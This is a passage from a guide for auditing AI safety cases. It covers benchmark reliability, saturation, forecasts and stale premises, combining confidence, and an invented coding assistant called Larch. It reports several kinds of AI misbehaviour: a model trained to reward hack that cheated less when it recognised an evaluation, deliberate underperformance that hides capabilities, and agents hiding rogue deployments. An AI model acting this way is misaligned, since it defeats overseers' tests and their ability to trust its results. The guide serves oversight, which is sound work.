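| Correct with the original wording | 70.6% |
| Correct with at least one wording | 87.2% |
| Correct with every wording | 46.1% |

Lucky guesses inflate the 87.2% score, because a model can pick the right answer to a multiple-choice question by chance. GSM8K requires a numerical answer, which is much harder to guess, so luck contributes much less to that result.

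Improving the software that runs a model can raise its score more than improving the wording of the prompt. Linford (2026), in *Nvidia's open harness moves the frontier to everyone*, reports that Nvidia raised Claude Opus 5's score on the public problems of ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning benchmark, from 30% to 100%. Nvidia changed only the harness, the software that runs the model as an agent. Engineers can tune a harness to problems they have seen, so the gain on new problems may be smaller. Still, 30% would have been 70 points too low as an upper bound on the model's score on the public problems.

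A developer can estimate an upper bound by adding an allowance to the score:

upper bound = top of the score's confidence interval + largest plausible gain from better prompts, tools or training

For Larch, the top of the interval is 73%. If a better harness could add ten points, the upper bound becomes 83%, well above the experts' average of 75%. The ten-point allowance is a premise and needs evidence, such as a record of how much the score rose with each method the developer tried.

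The developer also has to say exactly what it tested. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* points out that DeepMind did not make clear whether its "AI model" was only the language model or also included tools, long-term memory and guardrails. Published test conditions can also be wrong. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 first gave one test's limit as a million tokens, and a correction six days later changed this to unlimited. In a more serious case, models in one Anthropic evaluation had unintended internet access in 141,006 runs, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic discovered this only when it reviewed old tests after the incidents at OpenAI.

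### When consistency matters more than the best result

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark, built by Google researchers, for models that can do a task but don't do it every time. It has 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, arranged in groups of four close variants. The researchers tested 18 models, and the five best answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When the researchers required correct answers across repeated tries and all the variants in a group, the average fell to 85.8%.

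The results show that a score near 100% can hide a lot of inconsistency. They don't show how often models fail at easy tasks in general, because the researchers built the questions from ones that at least one leading model had already answered wrongly.

The figure an auditor needs depends on how the harm would happen. A criminal who can try an attack a thousand times needs Larch to succeed only once, so the developer should report Larch's best result over many attempts. Consistency matters more if a single mistake would end the attack. If errors were independent, a model that gets each step right 97% of the time would complete 20 steps without an error only about 54% of the time.

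The same inconsistency weakens a safety case that relies on a model to prevent harm. If a developer uses a model to detect dangerous requests, the auditor should ask how often the model misses one, since its best performance is almost irrelevant.

### Contamination and the direction of error

A benchmark is contaminated when its questions or answers are in the model's training data. The model may then reproduce a memorized answer instead of working it out. Reused questions increase this risk, and 38.2% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed contained material from earlier benchmarks or human exams.

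Developers can make mistakes about their own training data. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 originally said that the company had trained the model only on the public training questions of ARC-AGI-1, an earlier version of the reasoning benchmark. Anthropic then corrected this because the training material had also drawn on the public test questions. It also replaced a chart of public test scores with scores on a semi-private set that the model had not trained on.

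The best check for memorisation is a set of unpublished questions. If a model does much better on the public questions than on equally difficult private ones, it has probably memorised some of the answers. HLE has a private set for this purpose, but Scale Labs, which runs an HLE leaderboard, says on its methodology page that it doesn't report scores on the private set.

For an inability argument, contamination is less dangerous than most other errors. It makes the model look more capable than it is, so the developer may take unnecessary precautions.

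| Problem | Usual effect on the model's score | Effect on an inability argument |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers in the key | Too low | Falsely reassuring |
| Poor prompts or tools | Too low | Falsely reassuring |
| Deliberate underperformance by the model | Too low | Falsely reassuring |
| Contamination | Too high | Too cautious |

The last row, on contamination, changes if the developer is testing whether a model behaves well. A model that has seen the test scenarios in training may behave well in those and badly in others, so contamination makes the safety case falsely reassuring as well.

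An auditor short of time should start with the errors that favour the developer's conclusion. If Larch's score is too low because it had poor tools, the argument may fail. Contamination that raised the score doesn't undermine the argument if the score is still far below the danger level.

### Saturated benchmarks

A benchmark is saturated when models score so close to the maximum that it can no longer distinguish between them. *FrontierMat* (2026), which presents a benchmark for materials research, reports that two models from the Qwen family scored 94.8% and 94.9% on an older materials test but differed by 18.7 points on the FrontierMat benchmark.

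An inability argument based on a benchmark has two premises, that a dangerous model would score high and that this model scored low. If the model saturates the benchmark, the second premise is false, and the result is no longer evidence of inability at all. The high score doesn't prove that the model is dangerous, because a harmless model might also do well on an easy test.

In February 2026, Anthropic reported in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 that the model had saturated most of the company's automated evaluations, which could therefore "no longer provide useful evidence for ruling out ASL-4 level autonomy", a capability level in Anthropic's safety policy. The system card is quoted in gu-log's *Anthropic's Opus 4.6 Learned to Play Nice* (2026). According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic instead based its judgement mainly on the survey of 16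 employees that METR criticised. Saturation had therefore left the safety argument dependent mainly on opinion rather than test results.

The Next Web reported that by the August risk report, Anthropic's clearest evaluations no longer detected improvements. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes a passage about Model 2, a powerful model that Anthropic uses only internally. In that passage, the company was "less confident in this assessment" than in earlier reports because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities".

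Anthropic also used a newer benchmark called CoBench, on which models still score well below the maximum. Mowshowitz says it measures how often a model can find the root cause of a problem that Anthropic's staff have already solved. Anthropic estimates that a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85%. Model 2 scored 62.8%, while two earlier Anthropic models, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, scored 54.8% and 50.3%.

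This is better evidence than a saturated test, because Anthropic named a danger level and Model 2 fell short of it. But the 85% is the company's own estimate, and finding the cause of a known problem is only part of a researcher's job. The estimate is also for AI replacing the whole staff, while the warning threshold in Anthropic's policy is a doubling of the pace of AI progress. AI might double the pace long before it could replace everyone. So a score below 85% can't show that the models are below the warning threshold, and METR found it plausible that they had already crossed it.

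A developer can replace a saturated benchmark with a harder one, but the new test needs its own answer-key review, baseline and validity study. Some developers also extrapolate from past scores, which makes the premise of the safety claim a forecast.

### When the model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It can make test results less predictive of real use, because the model may behave differently when it doesn't detect a test.

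Anthropic researchers trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to reward hack, then gave it a coding test called ImpossibleCode. According to Mowshowitz's account of the August report, the model cheated significantly less when the researchers presented the test as an evaluation of reward hacking. It often wrote in its reasoning that it was holding back because the evaluation called for honest behaviour. This framing made little difference to the version from before the training.

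This model shows that a low rate of bad behaviour can come from a model recognising the test. Because the researchers had trained it to chase rewards, its behaviour doesn't show how often ordinary models do the same. A model could also hide a capability by deliberately doing badly, which DeepMind's safety case did not rule out.

Anthropic acknowledges as a limitation of its August report that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes, but argues that it only partly undermines its alignment tests. Mowshowitz objects that the problem is worst in the cases that matter most, since a dangerously misaligned model would have the strongest reason to behave well during a test. This is a good objection because an average over mostly harmless models can make evaluation awareness look minor, even if it would ruin the test for the rare dangerous model that the test is meant to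 catch.

An auditor can ask the developer to run the same tasks with and without signs of a test, and to compare the results with records of real use. If the results differ, the developer should not rely on the safer result. Similar results are not reassuring if the model recognised both versions as tests, which is difficult to rule out.

### What a developer should report

To work through the Larch example, an outsider would have needed the number of questions, each expert's score and the results of the answer-key review. The sentence "Larch scores below the expert baseline" includes none of these. Under reporting standards, developers should publish this kind of detail.

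McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues proposed one such standard in 2025, called STREAM (A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports). They consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. The first version covers benchmarks for chemical and biological risks, but most of its questions would suit any test of a dangerous capability:

- What threat does the test relate to, and what score would change the developer's assessment?
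- How did the authors write, check and grade the questions?
- Which version of the model did the developer test, with which tools and safeguards, and how hard did it try to bring out the model's abilities?
- How uncertain is the score, and how many times did the developer run the test?
- Who provided the human baseline, and under what conditions?
- How did the developer get from the results to its conclusion?

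STREAM comes with a three-page template, so a developer can't easily object that it takes too much work. Bean and colleagues offer a checklist for designing a benchmark. It covers defining the ability being tested, choosing representative questions and controlling for unrelated skills such as formatting. An auditor needs information about both reporting and design, because a developer can report every detail of its test and still have used a benchmark that doesn't measure the right thing.

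A complete report can also contain false statements. Anthropic has corrected statements about training data and token limits, details that a standard like STREAM would cover, and an outsider reading the first versions could not have spotted the mistakes. When a safety case depends on a score, the auditor should therefore ask for the test logs and regrade a random sample of the answers.

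## Forecasts and premises that go out of date

A test score measures a model on the day of the test, but a safety case has to hold for as long as people use the model, and often for its updated versions too. Developers rely on forecasts to cover that time. A developer may cite a forecast openly, such as a published estimate of when AI will be able to do a researcher's job, or only imply one through its testing schedule. For example, according to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, if a model stays below Google DeepMind's alert threshold, the company assumes that models it develops before the next regular test will stay below the dangerous level.

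Another common premise is that defences will be ready in time. This depends on a forecast for the threat and another for the defence, and an error in either can make the premise false.

Some findings are published with a forecast that they will go out of date. METR concluded in spring 2026 that AI agents inside four companies could not hide a large rogue deployment (a group of agents running without human permission) from an active investigation. But METR added in its *Progress Report* (2026) that more robust rogue deployments will become substantially more plausible "in the coming months". A developer who cited only the conclusion a year later would be relying on a finding that METR had expected to change.

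### Four kinds of forecast

A trend extrapolation extends a series of measurements into the future. Many forecasters use METR's time horizon, which is how long a human expert takes to do the software tasks that a model completes at a set success rate. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the horizon's doubling time at about 135 days in 2025, 185 days in 2024 and 210 days over the longer run. The horizon grows 6.5-fold in a year if it doubles every 135 days, compared with 3.3-fold if it doubles every 210. An auditor can refit the trend from different starting dates and check whether the premise still holds.

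The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has used time horizons to predict when AI will replace a leading company's software engineers. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), the group called this method serviceable but listed two "huge weaknesses". First, people strongly disagree about whether each doubling should take less time than the last, which can change the predicted date enormously. Second, nobody knows how long a time horizon AI would need to replace the engineers, or whether any would be long enough.

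An auditor can check who answered an expert survey, what exactly they were asked to predict and how far they disagreed. Surveys collect judgements, so there is no trend to refit. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would succeed at 80% of software tasks that take an expert eight hours or more. A developer could honestly cite any of three median answers: 2030 from experts, 2028 from superforecasters (people with excellent records on geopolitical questions) or 2037 from the public.

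A scenario model traces how one development leads to the next. The best known is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. That was the authors' most likely single year, and their medians were somewhat later. Many readers took 2027 as the central estimate, and the authors later added a note explaining the difference. An auditor should check whether a safety case cites the most likely year or the median, since the most likely year can be well before the median, the date by which an event has even odds of happening.

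Sentinel, a forecasting group, gave 2031 as its date for AI that is much better than the best human at every cognitive task. That date was the median of its forecasters' own medians, which ranged from 2028 to 2050. Sentinel had first published 2039 by mistake and then crossed it out, so a safety case that copied the original figure would have used a date eight years later than the group's actual forecast.

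| Kind of forecast | Data to ask for | Model form to check | Assumption to vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend extrapolation | Date and score of every model in the trend | Steady or accelerating growth | The period used to fit the trend |
| Expert survey | Individual answers and exact wording | How the survey defines the event | Whose median the developer uses |
| Scenario model | The source of each input | How one event leads to the next | How much AI speeds up AI research |
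| Forecasting group | Each member's estimate and reasons | How the group combines them | Median or early percentile |

The track record of forecasters is relevant to all four. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it somewhat less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. In September 2026, OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, the Navier–Stokes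 problem.

Underestimating AI progress is the dangerous error for an inability argument, but an auditor can't correct for it by moving every forecast date earlier. It is more useful to check a forecaster's record on similar questions. Most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment, and *AI 2027* predicted faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), two of its authors found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate they later raised to about 75%.

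The same caution applies to forecasts made by AI. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now match or beat the best people on ordinary questions, but that researchers still need to learn how well this carries over to other kinds. One such kind is the conditional question, about what will happen if someone takes a particular action. Safety cases often need answers to conditional questions, such as whether attacks will stay rare if the developer releases the model.

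### What the 2026 revisions would have done to a safety case

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project reported that its forecasts had barely changed. Three months later, its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) moved them much earlier. The group forecasts when a "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive, which is roughly when a company would rather have AI alone than the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. By November, all the authors thought it would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down.

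The biggest single reason Lifland and colleagues gave was a METR study of Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up. 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, which matches the 1.7-fold acceleration that Lifland and colleagues attribute to AI. Even the most aggressive version of their August model gave less than a 4% chance of an acceleration that large by November.

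An auditor can test how much the revised forecast depends on the 1.9 figure. According to *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on its assumptions about the difficulty of test questions. If AI's share stays at 80%, the acceleration due to AI would be between about 1.1 and 2.5. An acceleration at the bottom of that range would have given little reason to revise the forecast.

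The cause is also disputed. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (nostalgebraist, 2024), a comment thread that has run since 2024, points out that OpenAI's progress on a broad capability index also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason at length. Anthropic may have had the same one-time speedup a year later. That would be a good reason to doubt a runaway acceleration in 2027. But a safety case that used Anthropic's old rate of progress would still be out of date, because the models would be improving twice as fast as it assumed.

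Croxton (2026), in *'I was seriously wrong'*, reported that Sentinel moved its forecast from 2031 to about 2028. Before the revision, the latest median among its forecasters was 2050, so a developer who wanted a much later date could have found one within the same estimate. Suppose a developer had cited the group's 2031 date and planned to finish its defences in 2029. The revision would have put it about a year late instead of two years early, even though its citation was accurate when made.

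Planning around a median at all would have been the more fundamental mistake, because even if the median is right, there is a 50% chance that the event comes earlier. One Sentinel forecaster had already put the 10th percentile in 2027, and a developer that planned for that date would have had much less to change.

A safety case's allowance for future progress can run out quickly. In November, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before any later training (lower is better). From these data, Cotra and Denain (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a METR analysis, that loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year since February, roughly seven times as fast. A safety case written at the old rate would have allowed for a fall of 0.011 in six months,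 but at the new rate loss falls that much in less than four weeks.

The new rate may not last. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then released the benefit of two years' research at once. The rate could also differ elsewhere, because the measurements come from text in OpenAI's own codebase.

Loss also does not translate directly into danger. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index, largely because o3 had more reinforcement learning, a later stage of training. In 2026, by contrast, loss fell much faster, but two capability indices showed no matching jump. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR tentatively explains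 this by suggesting that models differ in how well they use longer outputs. A premise that predicts capability from loss alone would therefore have underestimated o3's gain over GPT-4o and overestimated the gains in 2026.

### Writing a forecast that an auditor can check

Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* shows how vague wording makes a forecast harder to assess. Anthropic had predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood, an AI safety group, had to define the term more precisely than Anthropic had before it could estimate the chance of this, which it put at about 6%. Redwood also wished that Anthropic had made intermediate predictions, so that people could check whether the forecast was on course before the final date.

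The safety case for Larch, the invented coding assistant, needs a forecast because the developer updates Larch often but repeats the full safety assessment only every six months. The developer claims that "no version of Larch will be able to break into a company's network before the next assessment." In tests, Larch completes half of the hacking tasks that take an expert three hours. Security experts estimate that a real break-in takes an expert eight hours, so the developer treats eight hours as the danger level.

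If the measure doubles every four months, its growth between assessments is:

2^(6 ÷ 4) = 2^1.5 ≈ 2.8

Three hours becomes about 8.5, so Larch passes the danger level before anyone tests it again. The result is very sensitive to the doubling time:

| Doubling time | Growth in six months | Larch's level after six months |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.8 times | 5.4 hours |
| 5.5 months | 2.1 times | 6.4 hours |
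| 4.5 months | 2.5 times | 7.6 hours |
| 4 months | 2.8 times | 8.5 hours |

These differences are realistic. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) cut the group's estimate of the doubling time for METR's measure from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5. A developer who had copied the older figure would have passed Larch, but an auditor using 4 months would have failed it.

The auditor can also turn the calculation round to find the longest safe interval:

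doubling time × log₂(danger level ÷ current level) = 4 × log₂(8 ÷ 3) ≈ 5.7 months

The assessment therefore comes about ten days late. But three hours is only a lower bound on what Larch can do. If better tools would already raise that to five hours, the longest safe interval is 4 × log₂(8 ÷ 5), or about 2.7 months. Poor testing can thus affect how long the premise holds more than whether the doubling time is 4 or 5.5 months.

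The developer therefore decides to repeat the full assessment after two months, on 1 February 2027, and to run a short test every month. It rewrites the premise in four parts:

| Part | Wording in the safety case |
|---|---|
| Probability | There is at most a 5% chance that any version of Larch will complete half of the eight-hour hacking tasks |
| Date | before 1 February 2027 |
| Trigger | If any version completes half of the six-hour tasks in a monthly test, |
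| Fallback | the developer will return all users to the previous version within two weeks, until it has finished a new assessment |

Someone could now notice if any part were wrong. Even if Larch's true level is already five hours, it will reach eight within two months only if the doubling time is under about three months. The 5% is therefore mainly an estimate of how likely such fast growth is, which the auditor can compare with past trends.

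The trigger has to leave time for the fallback. Larch could pass the trigger just after a monthly test, so up to a month might go by before the developer noticed, and the fallback takes two more weeks. In those six weeks the measure would grow by a factor of 2^(1.5 ÷ 4), or about 1.3, which would take Larch from six hours to about 7.8 hours, just under the danger level. The fallback also has to be possible. If the developer had published Larch's weights, the file that contains the trained model, it could not take back copies people had already downloaded.

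Probabilities are harder to check than triggers, because if an event with a 5% probability happens, the forecaster may have been unlucky. When an outcome that Lifland and colleagues had given a 4% probability occurred, they looked for faults in their model instead of attributing it to bad luck. If a forecast that the safety case depends on fails, an auditor should likewise look for faults in the model behind it, and check the developer's other forecasts that used the same method.

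Companies have begun to adopt triggers, but some are hard to observe. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes an Anthropic trigger that applies when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic wrote in a November filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on its Anthropic study, concluded from that study that the company had already crossed the threshold. The two disagree about both the speed of progress and its cause, so a developer could delay its response for months without breaking the rule as it understands it.

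Pretraining loss would be easier to observe. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that each company commit to a limit on loss that it won't cross until it can understand and monitor its models well enough. But Anthropic's chief science officer objects in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that loss leaves out reinforcement learning. A company could stay within the limit and still build a much more capable model, as OpenAI did in going from GPT-4o to o3. A trigger based on loss would need a second trigger based on what the finished model can do.

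### Withdrawn research that people still cite

Published findings also go out of date, though they usually have no set expiry date. A journal may retract a paper, declaring that readers should no longer rely on it, but other authors often keep citing it. Hsiao and Schneider (2021), in *Continued use of retracted papers*, examined 13,252 passages in biomedical articles that cited a paper after its retraction. Only 722 (5.4%) acknowledged the retraction.

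Brewin (2023), in *Inaccuracy in the Scientific Record and Open Postpublication Critique*, describes the same pattern in psychology and notes that retractions can be hard to discover. Failed replications are even easier to miss. When other researchers repeat a well-known study and can't reproduce its result, later papers often cite the original as before. The original carries no retraction notice, so an auditor who searches only a list of retractions will miss the problem.

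Preprints have no journal to retract them. In late 2024 a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) posted *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, which reported that scientists at a large company discovered 44% more materials when they used an AI tool. Leading economists praised it, but in May 2025 MIT announced that it had no confidence in the origin, reliability or validity of the data, and asked arXiv to withdraw the paper.

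A safety case could easily have cited that figure in early 2025 as evidence of how much AI speeds up research. The developer could have quoted the paper correctly, and an auditor who compared the premise with its source would have found nothing wrong. Only someone who asked to see the data might have found the problem. After May 2025, a quick search for the title would have revealed it. Auditors should therefore repeat that search whenever they renew a safety case. If the developer found the result through a newer paper, they should search for that paper too.

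### Changed tests and changed models

A premise can change because someone revises the measure. The AI Futures Project shortened its doubling time partly because METR had revised how it calculates time horizons. The models were the same, but old and new figures were no longer comparable. Humanity's Last Exam, which now exists in several versions, poses the same problem. When a test's version changes, the developer should recalculate the whole trend.

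Changes to the model are more predictable, because the developer makes them. The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case argued that situational awareness and some of the skills behind stealth also make a product more useful, so the company would be working to add the abilities whose absence was supposed to make the model safe. They wanted the safety case to include a separate argument stating what observed behaviour would invalidate it.

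An inability argument may also lapse before the developer has another to replace it. According to Bilge (2026), in *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI*, published by the campaign group ControlAI, OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it could no longer rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in one of its models. "Critical" is the most dangerous rating in OpenAI's safety framework. A developer in that position can't wait for a better test and needs an argument based on safeguards. Evidence for safeguards takes time to collect, so the developer has to start while the inability argument still holds.

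### Safety cases that change with the system

A dynamic safety case is one that people or software update as the system and its evidence change. In *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, Xiaofei Zhao proposes a way to automate much of this updating. Software stores each safety claim as a record containing the property, the test, the result, the supporting logs and the conditions under which the claim holds. The record also contains a cryptographic hash, a short code that is calculated from a file and changes if anyone alters the file. If a developer replaces a model, the new model's hash doesn't match the old record, and the software can block the release until new tests meet the safety policy.

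Claims can also depend on one another. In Zhao's example, a system that looks up documents before it answers counts as truthful only if its data are accurate and it finds the right documents. Zhao built a prototype and tried it on such a system, which shows that the method can run but not that it makes systems safer.

The method suits evidence that a computer can measure again. It works less well for cited premises, because a paper's file, and so its hash, can stay the same after other researchers refute its findings. A published forecast also stays the same when the trend behind it changes. For these premises, the developer needs to name someone to check for retractions, failed replications and revised forecasts, and to state how often that person will check.

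The reviewers of DeepMind's case recommend that outsiders ask how long a safety case is valid and why. A round number such as six months is not a justification. For Larch, the forecast expires on 1 February 2027, while the benchmark's comparison with real company networks might hold for a year. The case is valid only until 1 February, because a safety case stops being valid when any premise it depends on expires.

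The calendar should not depend only on public releases. METR considers assessing a company periodically much more promising than assessing one model when it goes on sale, partly because companies use their most capable models internally first. If Larch's developer tested only the versions it sold, its staff could be using a version above the danger level for months while the safety case still appeared current.

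## Dependent sources and the confidence that remains

Developers often cite several sources for an important premise. Five documents justify more trust than one only if they could have been wrong independently, though readers tend to trust a claim more when more documents support it. After checking each source, the auditor has to work out how many independent sources there are and how much doubt remains when the premises are combined.

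### Tracing citations to their roots

The developer of Larch, the invented coding assistant, needs the premise that the benchmark's exercises are easier than real break-ins. Suppose it cites five documents for this:

| Document | Where its support comes from |
|---|---|
| Benchmark paper | Its authors timed professional testers |
| Evaluator's report | The evaluator copied the benchmark paper's times |
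| Survey of twelve security experts | Nine of the twelve had read the benchmark paper |
| Second benchmark paper | Other researchers timed other testers, on exercises that also start at a login page |
| Larch's previous risk report | The developer cited a blog post by the evaluator, who had cited an early draft of the risk report |

To see how much support this provides, the auditor draws a box for each document, with arrows only to the documents it cites for this claim. The auditor then follows the arrows until they reach original data or reasoning. Here they end at two timing studies and the opinions of three experts who had not read the benchmark paper.

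The previous risk report and the blog post cite each other for the same statement, so neither adds any evidence for it. Circular citation can happen without dishonesty. For example, an evaluator takes a statement from a developer's draft, and a year later someone else at the company cites the evaluator's post as outside confirmation. The documents' dates usually reveal the circularity. The auditor finds the earliest version of the statement and asks its author what it was based on.

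Two root sources can share a weakness that no arrow shows, so the auditor should also compare their data, authors, funding and test design. If two teams analysed the same test logs, each could catch the other's arithmetic mistakes, but a fault in the logs would mislead both. Authors who worked on both sources may repeat a habit or defend an earlier result. In Greenberg's study of beliefs about a muscle disease, all four supportive papers that contained data came from one laboratory. If Larch's developer paid for both timing studies, it may have been able to keep a third one unpublished. The exercises in both studies start at a login page, so both teams would have missed how much easier a break-in is with a stolen password.

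Separate teams with no obvious connection can also make similar mistakes. *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims* (Bloomfield and Littlewood, 2004) mentions a study of how physicists measured constants such as the speed of light. For more than a century, physicists around the world overestimated the accuracy of their measurements, even though they repeated and reviewed one another's work. AI evaluators are a much smaller group, and the things they measure are far less well understood.

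### The effective number of sources

Clemen and Winkler (1985) showed in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* that a set of dependent sources provides only as much information as a smaller number of independent ones. They found that this number can be much smaller, and that the value of each additional source can fall very quickly.

In the simplest case, k sources estimate the same quantity with equal accuracy, and the errors of every pair have the same correlation r. If r is 0, the errors are unrelated. If r is 1, all the sources make the same error. The effective number of sources is:

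k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

The formula comes from setting two error variances equal and solving for n. The average of n independent estimates has an error variance of σ² ÷ n, where σ² is the variance of a single estimate. The average of k correlated estimates has an error variance of (σ² ÷ k) × (1 + (k − 1) × r).

| Correlation of errors | 3 sources count as | 11 sources count as | Any number of sources counts as at most |
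|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 11 | No limit |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.5 | 10 |
| 0.27 | 1.9 | 3.0 | 3.7 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

With a correlation of about 0.27, eleven sources count as three independent ones. The reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case reached the same number for its eleven awareness tests by asking what each test measured, not by estimating a correlation. Adding more sources of the same kind soon stops helping, as the last column shows. At 0.27, even a thousand sources would count as fewer than four.

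The correlation in the formula is between the sources' errors, not their results. Two good thermometers agree because they measure the same temperature, and this doesn't make them dependent. A citation graph doesn't show how correlated the errors are, so the auditor has to guess a range and see whether the answer changes much. The formula is also only a rough guide when a premise is a yes-or-no statement instead of a quantity, as many are. In *Combining Overlapping Information*, Clemen (1987) studied both yes-or-no questions and quantities for experts who share information, and found that sharing can have surprising effects.

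The assumption of equal correlation can matter too. Suppose the nine near-identical tests among DeepMind's eleven shared exactly the same error, while the other two had unrelated errors. The average correlation over all 55 pairs would be 36 ÷ 55, or 0.65, and the formula would give an effective number of only 1.5. That is correct for a plain average of the eleven results, which gives nine elevenths of the weight to what is really a single test. Merging the nine into one result before averaging would leave three independent results, so auditors should merge near-duplicates before applying the formula.

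### Adding up the doubt

Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) argue in their work on conservative claims about software that we can rarely be certain a safety claim is true. Some doubt will remain about every premise, and a conclusion that needs several premises is subject to the doubts about all of them.

If an argument's premises are independent, their probabilities multiply. Four premises that are each 90% likely to hold have a 0.9⁴, or about 66%, chance of all holding. Errors also compound along a citation chain. At the 8% rate of major quotation errors found in medicine, the chance that four successive authors all quoted without a major error would be 0.92⁴, or about 72%. An auditor who reads the root source doesn't have to rely on any of these quotations.

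Another method is to add the doubts about each premise. If five premises each have a 2% chance of being false, the doubts add up to 10%, so the probability that all five are true is at least 90%. This holds whether or not the premises are independent, because the chance that at least one is false cannot exceed the sum of the separate chances. The probability is exactly 90% only if no two premises can be false together, and it rises to 98% if the premises are either all true or all false.

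A shared source can raise or lower the probability of a conclusion, depending on how the argument combines the premises that rest on it. If the conclusion needs both of two premises, a shared source raises its probability, because the premises are more likely to be true together. If either premise would be enough, a shared source lowers it, because the premises are more likely to be false together, which makes each a weaker backup for the other.

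Multiplying the confidences and adding the doubts both require high confidence in each premise. Barrett and colleagues applied these methods to a small part of a cyber safety case, which had seven components. With 95% confidence in each component, multiplying gives 70% confidence in the overall claim, and adding the doubts gives at least 65%. To be 95% confident overall, a developer would need about 99.3% confidence in every component. Barrett and colleagues thought this would be very hard to achieve, especially for judgements about the future, and a complete safety case has many more components.

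Bloomfield and Rushby once recommended both methods for Assurance 2.0 but no longer do so for general use. As Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) explain in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, the calculated confidence falls at every level of the argument, so it is always very low at the top, almost regardless of how the argument works. Their new method starts by asking how the claims beneath a conclusion support it. They illustrate it with three claims that have confidences of 90%, 85% and 80%:

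| How the three claims support the conclusion | Calculation | Confidence in the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| All are needed, and their dependence is unknown | Add the doubts | At least 55% |
| All are needed, and they are independent | Multiply the confidences | 61.2% |
| All are needed in sequence, and each makes the next more likely | Multiply the conditional confidences | 76.1% |
| Each covers an equal, separate part of the problem | Take the average | 85% |
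| Each addresses the whole problem, but they overlap completely | Take the highest | 90% |
| Each addresses the whole problem, and their doubts are independent | Multiply the doubts | 99.7% |

The same three numbers can give a confidence anywhere from 55% to 99.7%, so deciding how the claims are related matters far more than estimating each one to the nearest percentage point. The last two rows differ only in whether the claims are independent, but the remaining doubt is 10% in one and 0.3% in the other.

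The older method, multiplying the confidences, is sometimes exactly right. Barrett and colleagues considered a claim that a developer would take a dangerous AI system out of service within a week. The developer would have to detect a new kind of attack (48% confidence), update the safety case (81%) and take the system offline (56%). The doubts add up to 115%, which leaves no confidence in the claim, while multiplying the confidences gives 22%. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that 22% is exact because each estimate already assumed that the earlier steps had succeeded.

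### When the argument itself is wrong

These calculations include only the doubts that someone has noticed and written down. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, deal with the flaws that nobody has noticed. When experts calculate that a catastrophe has a probability of one in a billion, they have really calculated its probability on the condition that their argument is sound. The overall probability is:

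P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Here X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound. The experts report P(X | A), the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is sound.

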